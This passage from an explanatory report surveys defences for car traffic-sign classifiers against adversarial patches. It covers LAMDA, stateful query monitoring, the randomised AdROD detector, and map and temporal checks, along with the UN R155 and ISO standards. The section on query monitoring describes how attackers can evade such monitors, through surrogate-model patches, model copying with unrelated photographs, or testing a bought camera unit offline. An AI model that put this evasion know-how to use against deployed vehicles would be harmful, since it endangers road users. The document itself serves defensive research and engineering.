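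In a comparison of LAMDA with nine older defences, each of the nine lowered accuracy for at least one combination of network, sign collection and test. Compressing the picture as a JPEG file before classifying it raised ResNet-18's accuracy on patched German signs by 8.7 points, twice as much as LAMDA did, but lowered it under shadows by 11.8 points. Reducing the number of colour levels raised ViT-B/16's accuracy against patches by 9.0 points but lowered ResNet-18's by 4.7. Averaging the labels of several noisy copies of each picture cut one network's accuracy on clean American signs by 72 points. A carmaker that chose a defence based on tests with one attack and one network could therefore make its cars easier to fool in other ways. The comparison excluded adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked pictures, because it covered only methods that train on clean pictures.

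In a printed test, the four networks classified a patched 35 mph sign from four distances between 0.8 and 4.6 metres. They labelled it correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 of 16 with LAMDA. Every result comes from the same patched sign, so the test is only weak evidence about other signs and patches. A moving car also has to read signs from much further away.

All the attacks were made on other networks and then transferred. This matches the position of an outsider attacking a car on the market, but it doesn't show how well LAMDA would resist someone who could compute patches on the protected network itself. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave that test to future work.

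### Noticing the search

A black-box search needs many queries, and most of them are small variations on one picture. The classifier's operator can keep a record of earlier queries and look for such a series, which is called stateful detection. It is difficult to tell an attack from normal use this way because harmless users also send similar pictures, such as frames from a fixed camera.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe a system that detects attacks in two stages. It first compares randomly chosen pieces of each new picture with pieces of earlier ones and groups pictures that share many of them. It then tracks how the score of one label changes within each group. The score varies randomly across frames from a fixed camera, but it follows a trend during an attack because each query builds on the answers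 to earlier ones. A standard statistical test can detect this trend. The system keeps its random choices secret because attackers who know how a monitor compares pictures can sometimes disguise their queries.

Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of five kinds of attack into thousands of ordinary photographs and camera frames. Their system flagged almost all the attack queries. On ImageNet, 6% of the queries it flagged were harmless, compared with 42% for Blacklight, an older monitor based only on similarity. Tuning Blacklight to avoid false alarms made it miss almost half of the attack queries. The new system recognised attacks after an average of about 45 queries on ImageNet and about 20 on a dataset of smaller images. It used about 25 megabytes of memory and took about five milliseconds per query.

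Most patch searches need far more than 45 queries, from a few hundred for Patch-RS to about 126,000 for GRAPHITE. Lee and colleagues did not test patch attacks or road signs, but two of their five attacks, Square Attack and the label-only method of Brendel and colleagues, are closely related to the patch searches. Attacks that run mostly on surrogate models could still go undetected, since the one by Wei and colleagues needed only 36 to 45 queries on average. Someone copying a classifier with a large set of unrelated photographs, as Woitschek and Schneider did, might also go undetected, because those queries do not resemble one another.

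Query monitoring works best for a hosted service, where the operator receives every query and can close the account behind a suspicious series. When the classifier is inside a car, an attacker who owns the car or has bought its camera unit second-hand can test the classifier without the manufacturer receiving the pictures. The car could run the monitor itself, but ordinary driving would probably trigger it. Every approach to a sign produces a series of similar frames in which the correct label's score tends to rise as the sign gets bigger, and the monitor is designed to detect that kind of trend. Monitoring also can't detect the most realistic threat to a production car, a patch computed entirely on public models, because the attacker never queries the car.

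### A detector that keeps changing

A patch computed in advance fits particular networks, so another defense is to keep changing the network. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for detectors, mainly to counter attacks that hide a sign. For each frame, it uses random numbers to generate up to ten slightly different versions of the detector. It also scrambles small blocks of the picture differently for each version, and each version has been trained to work with its own scrambling. The attacker cannot know the random numbers in advance, and a patch that fools one version often fails on the next.

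AdROD can run in two modes. In continuous mode, it uses all ten versions on every frame and treats strong disagreement among them as evidence that a patch is hiding something. This takes about 13 times as long as the plain detector and allowed only 5.4 frames per second on a small computer of the kind built into vehicles. In on-demand mode, the plain detector works alone while a tracker follows each detected object. A sign normally leaves the picture gradually, so if one vanishes abruptly and stays away for three frames, the system switches on the other versions to look for it. Until then, on-demand mode adds about 3% overhead, and the same computer processed 68.7 frames per second, compared with an average of 13.9 during an attack.

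Wu and colleagues put a printed patch on a stop sign on a private road and drove towards it from 20 metres away. The plain detector found the sign until the car was about 12 metres away, then missed it in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, AdROD missed it in 2.5% of frames in continuous mode and 5.8% in on-demand mode. The improvement was smaller in a second test, with a wide-angle camera on a car driving at 20 km/h, where the plain detector missed the sign in 72% to 76% of frames and AdROD missed it in 22% to 35%.

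Wu and colleagues tested the effect on driving by having a simulated car approach a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h. They counted a stop as safe if the car halted before the line, marginal if it halted on the line or slightly past it, and missed if it never began to brake for the sign. With the plain detector, results worsened rapidly as speed increased. With AdROD, the car missed no stops at up to 35 km/h in either mode. At 40 km/h, it still missed none in continuous mode but occasionally missed one in on-demand mode because the tracker had too few frames to work with.

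These runs assumed 20 frames per second, almost four times what the small computer managed in continuous mode. When Wu and colleagues reduced the rate to as few as five, continuous mode still missed no stops at 40 km/h, but on-demand mode missed more stops than it had at 20 frames per second. On-demand mode, which takes less computation, therefore suits slow traffic, while faster roads would need continuous mode or better hardware.

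AdROD also did well against attackers who knew everything about it except its random numbers. In a digital test on stop signs, these attackers hid the sign in at most 26% of the pictures, compared with 20% for attackers who knew only the plain detector. But AdROD does not deal with appearing attacks, and on-demand mode cannot help if the plain detector never finds the sign.

### Agreement over time and with a map

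In the outdoor test, the plain detector found the stop sign before the patch began to work. A car with spatial memorization would already have stored the sign, so the patch would probably have failed even if the car had no other defence. However, memorization makes appearing attacks easier.

Requiring several detections before the car accepts a sign has the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues' simulated car, for instance, braked only after detecting the sign in three frames within a short time. The table adds such a rule to the earlier example of a car that checks for a sign at five independent moments.

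| Rule | Appearing attack that works 10% of the time | Hiding attack that works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One detection is enough | 41.0% | 3.1% |
| At least three detections needed | 0.9% | 50.0% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates the weak appearing attack, but it makes the hiding attack 16 times as likely to succeed. A manufacturer could use different rules for different signs. For a stop sign, the car might slow down after a single detection, because ignoring a real one is dangerous. For a speed limit higher than the current one, the car could wait for several matching readings, since staying at the lower speed for another second does little harm.

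Checking signs against a map adds protection without this trade-off, because a sticker cannot change the map. Driverless cars already do this, and the same check could protect cars with a driver, at least when a permanent sign suddenly reads differently. A targeted attacker could still choose a false label that fits the map, and the check doesn't cover temporary signs.

### What manufacturers have to do

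The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, by showing that it has a working system for managing cybersecurity risks. For each vehicle type, it must then assess the risks exhaustively, take proportionate measures against them and test those measures before approval. The vehicles must be able to detect and prevent attacks. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report new attacks to the approval authority and confirm that its measures still work.

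The regulation's long list of threats that every assessment must cover does not include altered road signs. The closest entry is on manipulating the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The listed measure, preventing and detecting unauthorised access, would do nothing against a sticker on a public sign. Another entry, on falsified data, recommends comparing information from several sources, which could be done by checking a sign against a map.

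The list is only a minimum. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and if a listed measure is insufficient they have to find another. After a decade of published attacks, a manufacturer could hardly argue that patches are irrelevant to a car that adjusts its speed to traffic signs. But UNECE sets no minimum accuracy for patched signs and prescribes no test with them, so much depends on the manufacturer's own assessment and how closely the authority examines it. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes the process as an audit, with interviews and a review of the management system. Only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval, so it has to pass security requirements on to its camera and software suppliers.

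Two international standards describe how to do this work. One, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), covers cybersecurity risk management for a vehicle's electronics from the first concept to decommissioning. The Vehicle Certification Agency says the standard's requirements correspond closely to those of the UN regulation. The standard prescribes no particular technology, so a manufacturer can follow it without using any of the defences above, as long as it assesses and manages the risk.

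The safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards caused by inadequate design or performance when no part has broken down. A camera that misreads a dirty or faded sign is a typical case. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, but it explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. A camera might, for example, misread a speed limit sign because of a strip of tape like the one in McAfee's test. That error would fall under ISO 21448 if the tape got there by accident, but under ISO/SAE 21434 if someone put it there to fool cars.
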